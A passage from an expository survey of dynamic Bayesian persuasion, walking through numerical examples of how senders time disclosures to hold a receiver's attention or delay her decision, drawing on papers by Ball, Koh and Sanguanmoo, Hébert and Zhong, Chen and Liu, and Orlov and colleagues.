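Ely and colleagues connect the result to David Maister's 1993 observation that partners in professional firms often avoid telling junior staff how they are performing, to prolong the trial period. Maister advised against the practice because it can discourage strong performers. In the model, this discouragement appears as the higher reward, and the benefit of the practice can outweigh it.

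The two phases remain under several changes to the model. If the worker sometimes finds out about a success on her own, the first phase ends on the same date, but the sender rewards her less and gets less work. If she can succeed any number of times and the sender has to pay to observe her, he does better with repeated silent phases than with full disclosure when monitoring is expensive enough. But according to Ely and colleagues, if the success rate rises with time worked, a phase of partial disclosure follows the silence, and the phase of full transparency may disappear.

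### Reports that arrive late, then on time

When the receiver is working on a task, the sender's influence ends with the task. In a lasting relationship, the receiver keeps acting, so the sender must still have something to offer. Ball (2023), in *Dynamic Information Provision*, studies a receiver who repeatedly chooses a number. The receiver wants it to match a changing state that only the sender observes, while the sender wants it to exceed the state by a fixed amount β. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen number and the number they want. In one of Ball's examples, a leaker offers a news outlet further leaks in return for slanted coverage.

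The sender and receiver both want her choice to follow the state closely, which gives him a reason to inform her now. But the more she knows now, the less she needs his information later. To see this conflict in a two-period example, let β be 3, let the state change between periods by a random amount with variance 1, and ignore discounting. In the second period, she has nothing more to gain from pleasing him, so she chooses her best estimate of the state. He therefore reveals the state in that period if she did as he asked in the first, and tells her nothing if she did not.

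In the first period, he asks her to choose a number that lies above her estimate by a gap b. If he leaves her estimate with variance v, refusing would leave her with a variance of v + 1 in the second period, so she accepts if

b² ≤ v + 1.

The sender's loss in the first period is (3 − b)² + v, where b is the gap he asks for and v is the variance he leaves the receiver with. If he reveals everything, v is 0, the largest gap he can ask for is 1, and he loses 4. If he reveals nothing to a receiver whose initial variance is 4, the largest gap is 2.24 and he loses 4.58. He loses least, 3.5, when he leaves her with a variance of 1.25 and asks for a gap of 1.5.

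When the relationship has no end, the sender faces this choice at every moment. His best policy is to report exactly what the state was at some earlier date, with a delay that shrinks until it reaches zero. Ball proves that delayed reports can produce any path of uncertainty consistent with Bayes' rule, so the sender loses nothing by using them.

For example, let β be 3, let the state drift at random so that its variance grows by 0.1 a year, and let both players discount at 10% a year. If the receiver's estimate starts with a variance of at least 2.9, she first chooses a number 3 above it, which is the whole gap that the sender wants. For the first 5.2 years he gives her only noisy reports on where the state began, and they gradually become more precise. He then tells her exactly where it began, and from then on he reports its later values with a shrinking delay. The delay is nine months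 after 8.5 years and zero after 11 years. Over those 11 years, the gap shrinks from 3 to 1, where it stays.

The receiver accepts the permanent gap, even though by then she knows the state exactly and could choose it, because the state keeps moving and she needs further reports to follow it. If the reports stopped, the variance of her error would be 0.1 after one year, 0.2 after two and so on. Her average loss, weighted by her discount rate, would be 0.1/0.1 = 1. A gap of 1 gives her the same loss, since her loss is the square of the distance, so it is the largest gap the sender can ask of a fully informed receiver. If he wanted a gap of 1 or less, he would report the state without delay from the start and get the gap he wanted.

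If the state never changed, the sender would lose his leverage once the receiver knew the state, because she would never need another report. He would therefore never reveal it completely, and the gap and her uncertainty would both shrink towards zero without reaching it.

The threat also requires that the sender observe the receiver's actions. If he could not, she would always choose her best estimate, and he would do best to tell her everything at once. When β is too large for immediate reports to work, he can threaten to withhold a single period's report and then return to the best policy. Because he doesn't need to threaten permanent silence, he doesn't have to commit far into the future.

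A sender with several topics to report on should first reveal those that return fastest to their usual level and hold back the most persistent ones. News about a persistent topic stays useful for longer, so withholding it gives him more influence for the same loss of precision today.

### Paying with a fixed secret

In Ball's model, the sender can tell the receiver everything and still have new information to offer later, because the state keeps changing. If the state never changes, the sender has a limited amount of information and must decide how to release it over time. *Contracting over persistent information* (Zhao, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem for two possible states when the sender wants the receiver to take one particular action as often as possible.

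Suppose a consultant wants a manager to keep her current supplier, which brings her 1/2 per period. She could instead choose supplier A or B, only one of which is good. A brings 1 per period if it is good, B brings 2 if it is good, and the bad one brings nothing. She thinks B is good with probability 1/3, so without more information she expects 2/3 per period from either. The consultant gets 1 in each period in which she keeps the current supplier. The consultant and the manager both value the next period half as much as the current one, and his payoff is the weighted average over all periods.

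Whatever she believed, she would do better with one of the alternatives, so a single message gets him nothing. He has to promise her information in return for keeping the supplier, and to stop providing it if she switches. If he promises to reveal the truth after two periods, the longest she would wait, his payoff is 0.75. If he instead reveals the truth with probability 1/4 after each period, she is just willing to keep the supplier, and his payoff is 0.80.

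The best policy gives him 0.837. It reveals nothing at first, and then usually reveals the truth sooner when B is good than when A is good.

| period | chance that she still keeps the supplier | her belief that B is good, if she does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0 | she knows the truth |

We can see why this helps by treating the consultant's information as a budget. Knowing the truth would raise her average payoff from 2/3 to 4/3, so he has 2/3 to spend. Compared with knowing the truth, a period with the old supplier costs her 1/2 if A is good and 3/2 if B is good, or 1/2 + p if she believes in B with probability p. The share of periods that he can buy is therefore

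(2/3) / (1/2 + p*),

where p* is her average belief in B while she keeps the supplier. Random disclosure leaves p* at 1/3 and buys him 0.80. Revealing B first lowers p* to 0.297, because whenever she hears nothing, she concludes that B is less likely to be good. She then has less to lose by staying. When the wanted action is equally costly to her in both states, relative to what the sender gains from it, this advantage disappears and random disclosure is optimal.

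In this example, the manager always learns the truth eventually, because keeping the supplier is never her own best choice. Zhao and colleagues show that, in general, disclosures continue until the receiver knows the state or until the action the sender wants becomes best for her on its own merits. In the second case, the sender stops disclosing information and the receiver takes that action forever.

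If the current supplier brought her 0.9 instead of 1/2, she would willingly keep it whenever her belief that B is good was between 0.1 and 0.45. If she starts at 0.5, the consultant can say nothing in the first period and promise news in the second. With probability 0.18, he then tells her that B is good and she switches. Otherwise her belief falls to 0.39, she willingly keeps her current supplier, and he needs to tell her nothing more. His payoff is 0.91.

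He could get the same 0.91 with one message at the start that moved her belief to 0.45 or 1. Delay adds nothing because she would never choose A at these beliefs. Zhao and colleagues prove that a single message is always enough when the receiver has only two actions. If she took the action the sender wants at a loss on average, she would do better to take the other one every time. A promise of information can therefore never get her to do more than the best single message would. With three or more actions, information can also help her choose among the others, which is what the consultant offers in the first example.

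Their sender also gives information at the start more often than Ely and Szydlowski's, who does so only when the receiver would not begin otherwise. In the first example, a manager who believed in B with probability 0.4 would keep her supplier for a period in return for the truth in the next. The consultant could therefore say nothing at first, but his payoff would then be at most 0.72. He gets 0.75 by first telling her, with probability 0.1, that B is good. He loses her permanently when he does, but otherwise her belief in B falls to 1/3, and he can keep her by giving less information.

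## Choosing when to stop

The receivers in the last section acted against their immediate interest to benefit the sender, and got information in return. A reader of a news site, or a client whose lawyer bills by the hour, gives up only her time. She has one irreversible choice to make and decides when she knows enough to make it, and the sender earns something from every moment she waits.

### Ten periods of attention

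Suppose two states are equally likely. The receiver gets 1 if her choice matches the state and 0 otherwise, and each period of waiting reduces her payoff by 0.05. Guessing immediately gives her 0.5 on average, and knowing the state would give her 1, so information is worth at most 0.5 to her. Therefore, no policy can keep her waiting longer than 0.5/0.05 = 10 periods on average.

The sender can reach this limit by staying silent until period 10 and then revealing the state, or by revealing it with a 10% chance in each period. Under the second policy, waiting one more period lowers the receiver's payoff by 0.05 but gives her a 10% chance of learning the state, which is worth 0.5 to her. She is therefore just willing to stay, however long she has already waited.

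The receiver does not care which policy she faces, because only her average wait matters to her. The sender may care a great deal. Here is what he earns if an advertiser pays him 1 per period, but only for certain periods:

| advertiser pays for | truth in period 10 | 10% chance each period |
|---|---|---|
| every period | 10 | 10 |
| the first ten periods | 10 | 6.5 |
| periods after the tenth | 0 | 3.5 |

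The sender's payoff is concave in the length of the visit with the second advertiser and convex with the third. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2022) prove in *Attention Capture* that the two policies are the extremes. A sender with a concave payoff should disclose everything at one date, and a sender with a convex payoff should keep the chance of disclosure constant over time.

The convex sender cannot keep the receiver waiting with a more extreme gamble, such as revealing the truth in period 1 or period 19 with equal probability. The receiver would agree to this at the start, since the average wait is still 10 periods. But if she heard nothing in period 1, she would leave, because waiting 18 more periods would cost her 0.9 for information worth 0.5. With a constant chance of learning the truth each period, her expected remaining wait is always exactly 10 periods, the longest she will accept.

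Under both policies her expected payoff is 0.5, the same as if she had guessed at once. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that this equality holds under every optimal policy for a sender who always wants more of her time. With a constant chance, she waits more than ten periods 35% of the time, and in those cases she would have done better not to start. She keeps waiting because she can't recover the periods she has already spent.

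### One path of beliefs

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that if a sender can produce some distribution of stopping dates, he can also produce it with a policy in which the receiver learns the state completely when she stops and, until then, holds beliefs that follow a single path fixed in advance. More complicated policies, such as giving her weak evidence and later contradicting it, or letting her stop at many different beliefs, don't make any other distributions possible.

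The proof changes an arbitrary policy in two steps. First, whenever the receiver would have stopped, the sender tells her the whole truth, which makes waiting for that moment more attractive. Second, he merges all the messages after which she would have continued into one. Suppose two such messages were equally likely, and each left her believing in a different one of the two states with probability 0.6. She could have got 0.6 by stopping after either message. After the merged message, she believes in each state with probability 0.5 and can get only 0.5 by stopping, so she is at least as willing to continue.

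The path can also always be chosen so that full information never loses value to the receiver, which means she grows no surer while she waits. With two equally likely states, she starts at the point of greatest uncertainty and remains there. If the first state instead has probability 0.3, information is worth 0.3 to her, enough to justify waiting 6 periods. A sender with a concave payoff stays silent for those 6 periods. A sender with a convex payoff reveals the state with probability 1/2 in the first period, and nine times out of ten he reveals the likelier state. If she hears nothing, she now finds the two states equally likely, and he can offer her a 10% chance of learning the state in each period from then on.

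With more than two actions, the move can take time. Suppose the state is 0 or 1 and the receiver picks any number between them, losing the square of its distance from the state. At belief μ that the state is 1, full information is worth μ(1 − μ). If waiting costs 0.01 a period and her belief starts at 0.2, the only news a convex sender gives at first is that the state is 0. This news arrives in the first period with probability 20%, and if it doesn't, her belief rises to 0.25. Without such news, her belief then passes through 0.29, 0.32 and 0.36, and reaches 0.5 after ten periods. The probability that she is still waiting by then is 0.4. From that point on, he reveals the state with probability 4% each period, whichever state it is.

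With three or more states, beliefs can reach the point of greatest uncertainty by several routes. On a faster route, more receivers leave early, while a slower one delays the time at which the sender can most easily keep the rest waiting. The better route depends on how the sender values time, so a single policy is no longer optimal for all convex payoffs.

### Blocks of silence

The single date and the constant chance are both examples of what Koh and Sanguanmoo call block structures. The sender divides time into blocks and says nothing during a block. At the end of each block, he reveals the state with some probability, and otherwise leaves the receiver indifferent between stopping and waiting through the next block. In the example with two equally likely states, the required probability is the length of the block divided by 10, so he must reveal the state 30% of the time after a three-period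 block and always after a ten-period block. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare the blocks to the ads that viewers cannot skip on video and music services.

If the receiver starts at the point of greatest uncertainty, or if there are only two states and two actions, then every feasible distribution of stopping dates with a given average is a mixture of distributions produced by block structures. The sender's expected payoff is linear in the distribution, so some block structure is best for him, whatever the shape of his payoff.

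Marketing researchers often find that consumers ignore an advertisement at first, then respond strongly, and finally tire of it. This gives the sender a payoff that is first convex and then concave. An extreme case is a sender who collects a bonus if the receiver is still there in period 30. Under his best policy, he offers the 10% chance for twenty periods, says nothing for ten, and reveals the state at the end. She reaches period 30 with probability 12%, compared with 5% if he offered the 10% chance throughout and zero if he revealed everything in period 10.

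The sender may also care what the receiver chooses. Suppose the judge starts at a 0.3 probability of guilt, the prosecutor wants both a conviction and her time, and each period of waiting lowers her payoff by 0.05. If he sends one message after T periods, she must gain at least 0.05T from it, so his highest possible chance of conviction is 0.6 − 0.05T. For two states and two actions, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a sender who adds his payoffs from the receiver's choice and her time does best either to ignore persuasion and hold her attention as long as he can, or to persuade her once at a fixed date.

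### The price of keeping her waiting

That conclusion fails if a conviction is worth more on some dates than on others. *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* gives a method for this case and any other in which both parties' payoffs depend on the state, the action and the date.

Merging the messages after which the receiver continues, as above, again simplifies the problem. The sender needs to choose only how likely she is to stop at each combination of belief and date, subject to two conditions. Her stopping beliefs must average to the prior, and at every date t she must be willing to continue:

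E[u(μ, τ) | τ > t] ≥ u(μₜ, t).

Here u(μ, t) is the receiver's payoff from stopping at date t with belief μ, τ is the date she stops, and μₜ is her belief at date t if she has only been told to continue. There is one such condition per date, whereas the original problem had one for every possible history of messages.

The next step puts a price on each condition, which measures how much the sender would gain if it were slightly looser. Let Λ(t) be the sum of the prices of all dates before t, and v(μ, t) the sender's payoff if she stops with belief μ at date t. The best policy concavifies the function

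ℓ(μ, t) = v(μ, t) + Λ(t) u(μ, t) − Q(μ, t).

The middle term is there because a receiver who expects to do well at date t is easier to keep from quitting at every earlier date. Q is the corresponding deduction, which adds up, weighted by the same multipliers, what a receiver with belief μ would have got by quitting at each earlier date and making the choice that looked best then. As in the single-message theory, the function must never lie above some linear function of the belief, and must touch it at every combination of belief and date that the policy uses, but here the same linear function must work for all dates.

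The ten-period example shows how this works. Let f(t) be the sender's value of holding the receiver until t, and let time run continuously. Suppose he reveals the state at a constant rate of 10%. Every date is then in use, so ℓ has to be equally high at all of them for a receiver who has just learned the truth. This requires

Λ′(t) = 0.1Λ(t) − 2f′(t),

and the solution is that Λ(t) equals 20 times a weighted average of the sender's marginal value of time after t. Since Λ is a sum of prices that cannot be negative, it cannot fall. It never falls if f is convex. If f is strictly concave it would have to fall, so a constant rate cannot be best. The right guess is then one date, and the only price is the one at the start, 20f′(10). If f(t) = t, both give a price of 20, because one unit of the receiver's payoff buys 20 periods of her time.

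To use the method, one has to guess correctly which beliefs and dates the best policy uses, then check that the guess passes the test. *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* reports that one can also solve for the prices numerically.

### A prosecutor who gains from publicity

Suppose the prosecutor gets 1 plus 0.1 for every month the trial has lasted if the judge convicts, and nothing if she acquits. The judge loses 0.05 for each month she waits. If the prosecutor can send only one message, he does best to send it after one month. His expected payoff is then 0.605, hardly more than the 0.6 he gets with no delay.

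The best policy gives him 0.73. Like the prosecutor, he begins with a single message that splits the judge's belief in guilt between 0 and 0.5, so she acquits 40% of defendants at once. For the next ten months he looks only for conclusive evidence of innocence, which clears the remaining defendants at a rate of 5% a month. If he finds none, her belief climbs from 0.5 to 0.82 over the ten months, and she then convicts. She convicts only 36% of defendants, but each conviction is worth 2 to him.

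The prosecutor wants convictions, but he searches for proof of innocence because late convictions are worth the most to him, and this search produces acquittals early and convictions late. If delay made convictions relatively less valuable, for instance by increasing his chance of a plea bargain, he would search for proof of guilt and accept an acquittal if the search went on too long. Other models of persuasion often assume that evidence arrives as "good news" or "bad news", whereas here the sender's preferences about timing determine which kind arrives. The more a conviction is worth at the outset, relative to what delay adds, the sooner he stops searching, and in the limit he returns to the single message.

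### Attitudes to uncertain dates

Someone who prefers a fixed date to a random date with the same average is time-risk averse, and someone with the opposite preference is time-risk loving. *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* shows that these attitudes determine much of the structure of the best policy for any number of states and actions.

If the sender wants delay and both parties' payoffs are convex in the stopping date, at least one of them strictly, the receiver is indifferent between stopping and continuing at every date up to the last on which she might stop. These conditions hold, for example, when the sender earns the same amount every period and the receiver discounts the gain she is waiting for. The sender needs only two messages, "stop" and "continue".

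If both payoffs are strictly concave in the date, all stopping happens inside a limited window. The window is narrower the more concave the payoffs are and the less their slopes depend on beliefs, and it shrinks to one date if time affects everyone's payoff in the same way at every belief. Before the window opens, the receiver never stops. During this time, the sender in the paper gives her inconclusive news, called suspense, that makes her belief jump back and forth while leaving her no better off than if she stopped. His use of suspense does not depend on her enjoying it. A sender who can commit to a plan could say nothing during this time, but suspense matters to one who cannot, because it gives him a reason to keep his promise, as the next section explains.

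In the courtroom model, the period of suspense before the prosecutor begins to search for proof is longer when his payoff from delay is more concave.

### Disclosing the middle first

When the state can be any number in a range, the sender also has to decide which values to reveal first. In an example from the same paper, an investor chooses between a safe asset that returns 1/2 and a risky one that returns θ, which is between 0 and 1. She discounts the future, so a delayed return is worth less to her. A central bank runs stress tests that reveal θ. It wants her to invest early if θ is below some level and late if θ is above it, because the economy is then overheating.

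If the bank stayed silent only when θ was high, the investor would take silence as good news and buy the risky asset at once. She waits only if silence might also mean that θ is very low, so the bank has to withhold some bad news too. Its best policy reveals θ if it lies in a middle interval and stays silent if it lies in either tail. The interval then widens in both directions until it covers every value of θ.

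Suppose every value of θ is equally likely and the bank wants the investor to wait when θ is above 0.75. At the start, the bank reveals θ if it is between 0.04 and 0.75. An investor who hears nothing expects a return of 0.75 from the risky asset, but she is willing to wait because there is a 15% chance that it returns less than 0.04. The bank widens the interval over time, keeping its upper end equal to the return she expects if she hears nothing. A value revealed at the upper end is therefore never better than she expected. If she discounts at 5% a year, the bank will have revealed θ, whatever its value, after 3.3 years.

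The paper compares this pattern to the spring of 2020, when the US Federal Reserve published no economic projections in March and the Bank of Canada declined to give a base-case forecast in April. The comparison is loose because the Bank of Canada gave uncertainty as its reason, and a bank that does not know the state differs from one that has designed its tests to stay silent about the extremes. Companies that reaffirm their earnings guidance when results are on track are a closer match, because investors read their silence as a sign of a large miss or beat.

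### A receiver who can absorb only so much

In the models so far, the receiver could learn the whole truth instantly. *Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2026) limits how fast she can process information, measured by how quickly her uncertainty falls. The sender earns money from the information the receiver processes, like a platform that shows advertisements in proportion to content.

In Hébert and Zhong's example, two states are equally likely. The receiver gets 1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one, and she loses 2 per unit of time. Her capacity allows signals that are frequent and weak or rare and precise, but not both frequent and precise. The first two rows of this table come from the 2022 version of their paper, and the third follows from requiring that she be just willing to wait.

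| signal | her belief after it | average wait | her gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| best for the receiver | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| rarer and more precise | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| best for the sender | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0 |

The sender makes the receiver wait almost four times as long as she would choose, and she ends with a more extreme belief. Hébert and Zhong prove that both effects hold generally. One optimal policy, which they call dilution, leaves her belief unchanged until a decisive message arrives at a random time. On a platform, this would look like a stream of mostly irrelevant items with an occasional decisive one.

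As in *Attention Capture*, the receiver gains nothing from the sender, but her final beliefs differ. When the receiver has unlimited capacity, the sender reveals the whole truth when she stops, because that is worth the most to her and so keeps her waiting longest. Here her capacity is limited, so a more precise message also takes her longer to absorb, and the sender raises the precision only until the extra delay cancels out her gain.

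Which information she gets depends on what earns the sender money. Hébert and Zhong give the example of a teacher whose student cares only about passing a test. A teacher who values all learning equally gives her only material for the test, and more of it than she would choose. A teacher who values only what is not on the test gives her the same test material she would choose for herself, and mixes in as much other material as he can without making her leave. With the numbers above, she would be 0.73 sure of the answer to the test question under either her own best plan or this teacher's, but under his plan she would spend more than half of her time on the other topic.

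The sender's advantage comes from being able to move the receiver's belief in one large jump. If there were two states and her belief could change only continuously, she could stop as soon as it reached the level she would have chosen, so the sender could do no better than give her the policy she likes best.

### Impatience and disagreement

A constant cost per period means that the receiver cares only about the average date. Saeedi, Shen and Shourideh (2024), in *Getting the Agent to Wait*, let both parties discount the future instead, and a receiver who discounts prefers a gamble over dates to its average. Suppose she discounts at 10% a period and gets 1 for the right choice between two equally likely states. She will wait 6.9 periods for a certain disclosure, but 10 periods on average for one that arrives at random at a constant rate. The sender values the time she spends, discounted at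 his own rate:

| sender's discount rate | truth after 6.9 periods | truth at random, rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| 10% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 3.3 |

A sender more patient than the receiver releases information gradually, while a less patient one waits and reveals everything at once. Liu's supervisor also waits and reveals everything at once, for the same reason. In both models the receiver likes gambles over dates, the sender dislikes them, and the less patient party has the stronger preference. A proportional tax on advertising revenue would not change the sender's policy unless it drove him out of business, because it would reduce all his payoffs by the same proportion.

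Saeedi and colleagues also let the sender and receiver start with different beliefs and know that they disagree. Suppose the receiver thinks state 0 has probability 0.7 and the sender thinks 0.5. If the sender promises to tell her when the state is 0, she sees a 70% chance of getting this news, while he sees only a 50% chance of having to give it. The promise is therefore worth more to her than he expects to lose by making it. Saeedi and colleagues call the result catering to the bias, because the sender first discloses the state she already leans towards. If she is more patient than he is, he always does this after an initial silence, and reveals the other state at the end. If he is more patient, he does it only when their beliefs are far enough apart, since news of a state she already expects is also less useful to her.

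When receivers differ in beliefs that the sender cannot see, he must give everyone the same news, as a newspaper does. He then has to release news faster, because he cannot keep all of them as uncertain as he would like, and he may let one group leave before it knows the truth. Personalised news comes more slowly, but everyone leaves knowing the state. In a numerical comparison, the two groups' beliefs drift apart under both arrangements, and not clearly more when news is personalised. This is evidence against the common view that personalisation polarises people, though only within a model where all news is true.

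### A sender who wants her to stop on time

Most senders in this section want the receiver to wait as long as possible, but some have an ideal stopping date. A doctoral supervisor, for example, may want a student to give an uncertain project a proper try but drop it before it becomes a dead end. Chen and Liu (2026) study this kind of sender in *Accelerator and Brake*.

The project may be infeasible, and nobody knows whether it is. If it is feasible, a breakthrough comes at rate λ. The sender alone knows whether a breakthrough would be worth a lot or a little to the receiver. She can give up at any time for a safe option worth z. Without further news she stops at

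(1/λ) ln[ p/(1 − p) × (λy − (λ + r)z)/(rz) ],

where p is the initial probability that the project is feasible, y the value she expects from a breakthrough and r the discount rate. The sender's ideal date has the same formula with his own payoffs.

Suppose p is 1/2, breakthroughs come once a year on average, and the supervisor and student both discount at 10% and value the safe option at 1. A breakthrough is worth 1.6 to the supervisor and either 3 or 1.2 to the student. The supervisor wants the student to stop after 1.6 years. She would stop after 2.9 years if she were certain that a breakthrough was worth 3 to her, and immediately if she were certain it was worth 1.2. If she thinks the probability that it is worth 3 is 0.1, she stops after one year, which is earlier than he wants, and if she thinks it is 0.5, she continues for 2.3 years, which is longer than he wants.

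Chen and Liu prove that the sender needs at most two disclosures. The first, the accelerator, comes before his ideal stopping date. If the value is low, he sometimes reveals it, so a student who hears nothing becomes more hopeful and continues. The second, the brake, comes after that date. If the value is high, he sometimes reveals it, so a student who hears nothing becomes less hopeful and stops. If the student would continue past the ideal date on her own, the sender needs no accelerator, and a single message at the start does as well as any policy over time.

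The two disclosures constrain each other. If the first makes the student too hopeful, she is harder to persuade to stop later. If the second tells her too little, she has less reason to continue until then. A student whom the supervisor advises to stop must also prefer stopping to carrying on, a condition that senders who only want more time can ignore.

Before the ideal date, the sender chooses between disclosing at one date and releasing information gradually. Chen and Liu give a test that compares the two parties' payoffs at each date. It uses the ratio of the second derivative of a party's payoff with respect to the stopping date to the first derivative. This ratio is the negative of the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, the standard measure of risk aversion. Where the sender's ratio is higher than the receiver's, he should release information gradually, which makes the stopping date uncertain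 but later on average. Where it is lower, he should disclose at one date, even though stopping is then earlier on average.

The test reproduces the earlier results. A receiver with a constant waiting cost has a ratio of zero, so the sender should disclose gradually where his payoff is convex and at one date where it is concave. If both parties discount, each one's ratio is minus his own discount rate, and a sender who is more patient than the receiver discloses gradually. The test is local, so it also covers a sender whose attitude changes over time, such as the one with the bonus in period 30, who discloses gradually at first and then stays silent until a fixed date.

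In Chen and Liu's model, the sender and receiver view uncertain stopping dates differently even when they discount at the same rate, because the project and the safe option are worth different amounts to each. The two disclosures remain best if the receiver is more patient than the sender or only somewhat less patient. If the receiver's impatience passes a certain threshold, the sender may release the bad news before the ideal date gradually over an interval, combining both kinds of release. A sender whose receiver would otherwise quit too early must also be able to commit to the whole plan.

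## When the sender cannot promise future information

In the ten-period example, the sender stays silent and promises to reveal the state in period 10, but when that period arrives he would rather break his promise. The receiver is still as uncertain as she was at the start, so he could keep her waiting another ten periods by making the same promise again. If he can commit only to his next signal, she will foresee this and guess at once. Some senders lose a great deal when they cannot make long promises, but others, including this one, can avoid any loss by changing how they release information.

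### A company that wants to delay a recall

In *Persuading the Principal to Wait*, Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov (2020) study an irreversible decision whose value keeps changing. In one application, a regulator decides when to recall a drug already on sale, and the drug's maker can run more trials. The drug is either harmful or harmless, and at first nobody knows which. A public measure of risk, X, moves up and down at random.

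Suppose the regulator's payoff is X − 1 from recalling a harmful drug and −1 from recalling a harmless one. The company's payoffs are X − 3 and −3. Both discount at 4% a year, and X has no trend and a volatility of 20% a year. Because a recall is final and the risk may fall again, the regulator waits until X is past her break-even point. If she gets no news from the company and thinks the drug is harmful with probability y, she recalls it when X reaches 2/y. If the company knew the drug was harmful, it would want the recall at X = 6.

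Suppose X is 2 today and y is 0.75. On her own, the regulator would act when X reaches 2.67. With full commitment, the company says nothing until X reaches 4 and then reveals everything, and the regulator is barely willing to wait. But when X reaches 4, the company would rather wait until X reaches 6, so without commitment the regulator does not believe its promise to reveal everything at 4.

The company can still use today's signal. When X reaches 2.67 and the regulator is about to act, the company starts running trials that expose a harmful drug at random moments. As long as they find nothing, her belief falls just fast enough to stay at her threshold of 2/X as the risk rises. By X = 3.6, the trials have exposed 58% of harmful drugs, and her belief is down to 0.56 if they have found nothing. She is then willing to wait until X = 6, when she can trust the company to reveal the truth because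 it will want a harmful drug off the market.

| what the company can do | when the regulator recalls a harmful drug | company's payoff | regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | at X = 2.67, along with harmless ones | −0.56 | 0.56 |
| choose today's signal only | 58% between X = 2.67 and 3.6, the rest at 6 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| commit to a full policy | at X = 4 | 0.19 | 0.56 |

The payoffs are relative to never recalling the drug. The regulator gains nothing from the leaks because a recall would have been right for her after either result. The judge gains nothing for the same reason.

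Suppose the regulator starts at y = 0.5. She is then willing from the beginning to wait until X = 6, so the company needs no leaks or commitment. Her payoff also rises, from 0.25 to 0.28. The cutoff between the two cases is 0.56, the belief at which the leaks stopped. It would be 0.75 if the company put the cost of a recall at 2, which would lower its ideal recall point to X = 4. Whether a promise is believable therefore depends on both the regulator's initial belief and how far apart the two sides' interests are.

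Orlov and colleagues suggest that commitment may be one reason drug companies hand trials to outside research organisations. Their model predicts that outsourced trials come later and are more informative than those a company runs itself.

### A sender in a hurry

A sender who wants early action has the opposite problem, because he cannot promise to keep quiet. Suppose a product manager wants headquarters to launch a new product, and X is now the size of the market. Launching is worth X − 1 to headquarters if customers like the product and −1 if they do not. Either way, the manager gets 2 more than headquarters because he enjoys running the product. Let X be 3 and the probability that customers will like the product be 0.7. If no further information were available, headquarters would launch immediately, because X exceeds 2/0.7, and the manager's expected payoff would be 3.1.

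If the manager can commission market studies, headquarters no longer launches. If the market shrank to 2, headquarters would not launch even a product that customers were certain to like, and the manager would then reveal everything. A launch is worth the discount factor (Xy/2)² to someone waiting for it, which is convex in the belief y, so full disclosure brings launches forward on average. Because the market may shrink, headquarters has a reason to wait for that information, and with a belief of 0.7 it waits until X is at least 3.5.

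In one equilibrium, headquarters refuses to launch until it knows the truth. It loses nothing by waiting, because it expects to learn the truth in the next instant. Partial evidence would not speed up the launch, so the manager reveals everything at once and gets a payoff of 2.8. Orlov and colleagues show that his payoff is below 3.1 in every equilibrium where behaviour depends only on the current belief and X, and that he would be better off if he had no way to study the market.

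With commitment, he could use the prosecutor's strategy. If headquarters started at a belief of 0.4, he would split it between 0 and 2/3, promise to say nothing more, and get a launch 60% of the time. Without that promise, headquarters would wait for the next study even at a belief of 2/3. Orlov and colleagues compare this to the Coase conjecture that a monopolist who cannot promise to keep prices high has to charge a low price from the start.

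### Information that cannot be taken back

The sender in the ten-period example can do better than the drug company. Suppose each extra period of the receiver's attention is worth a little less to him than the one before, and his best policy with full commitment is to disclose in period 10. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that he can hold her attention for the same ten periods without that commitment by revealing the truth in stages.

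After one period, the sender makes the receiver 0.55 sure of one of the two states. Her confidence in the state she favours then rises by 0.05 each period until she is certain in period 10, but which state she favours can change. From 0.55, for example, she becomes 0.60 sure of the same state with probability 3/4 and 0.60 sure of the other state with probability 1/4.

The receiver still waits ten periods, but the sender is no longer tempted to change the plan. After four periods she is 0.70 sure, so learning the full truth is worth only 0.30 to her. Since each period of waiting lowers her payoff by 0.05, she will wait at most six more periods on average under any new plan, and a sender with diminishing returns prefers six certain periods to a gamble with the same average. He cannot make her willing to wait as long as she was at the start, because he cannot make her forget what she has learned.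 Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that money is different, since a party who hands over money can also take it away.

Their general proof starts from an optimal policy and adjusts the receiver's beliefs until she is indifferent between stopping and continuing whenever she continues. Suppose the sender could then gain by switching to another plan partway through. The receiver would follow the new plan only if it gave her at least her payoff from stopping, which is all she was getting under the old plan. Her reasons to wait at earlier dates would therefore be at least as strong as before. The sender could then have included the switch in his original policy and done better, which contradicts that policy's optimality.

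The result still relies on the sender's commitment within each period. He announces each signal before the receiver decides whether to wait for it. If he could withhold the last instalment of information after she had spent the period waiting, he would gain another period of her time.

A sender with increasing returns does not need instalments. Under the constant 10% chance, a receiver who has heard nothing is in the same position as at the start, so the plan that was best then is still best. *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* uses a more general version of the result, in which both parties' payoffs can depend on the state, the action and the date. In that version, any outcome that is best for the sender under full commitment is also a subgame perfect equilibrium outcome without it. The suspense in that paper keeps the sender's promise believable in the same way as the instalments do.

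### When the receiver has another reason to continue

Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the receiver's payoff from acting falls over time in every state, so the only reason to wait is to learn more. The regulator does not fit this assumption, because she loses nothing by leaving a harmless drug on the market. Neither does the doctoral student in Chen and Liu's model, who may want to continue her project because she would value a breakthrough.

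In the ten-period example, two beliefs at every stage leave the receiver indifferent between stopping and continuing, one favouring each state, and the sender can move her to either. The student has only one such belief at any date. She strictly prefers to continue if she is more hopeful, and she quits if she is less hopeful. The sender therefore cannot spread his news over earlier dates and keep her indifferent throughout.

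In the earlier example, a student thinks there is a 0.1 chance that a breakthrough would be worth 3 to her. She would stop after one year, but her supervisor wants her to work for 1.6 years. His best plan is to disclose bad news once, at an early date. This plan fails if he cannot commit to it, because he would delay the disclosure when the date came.

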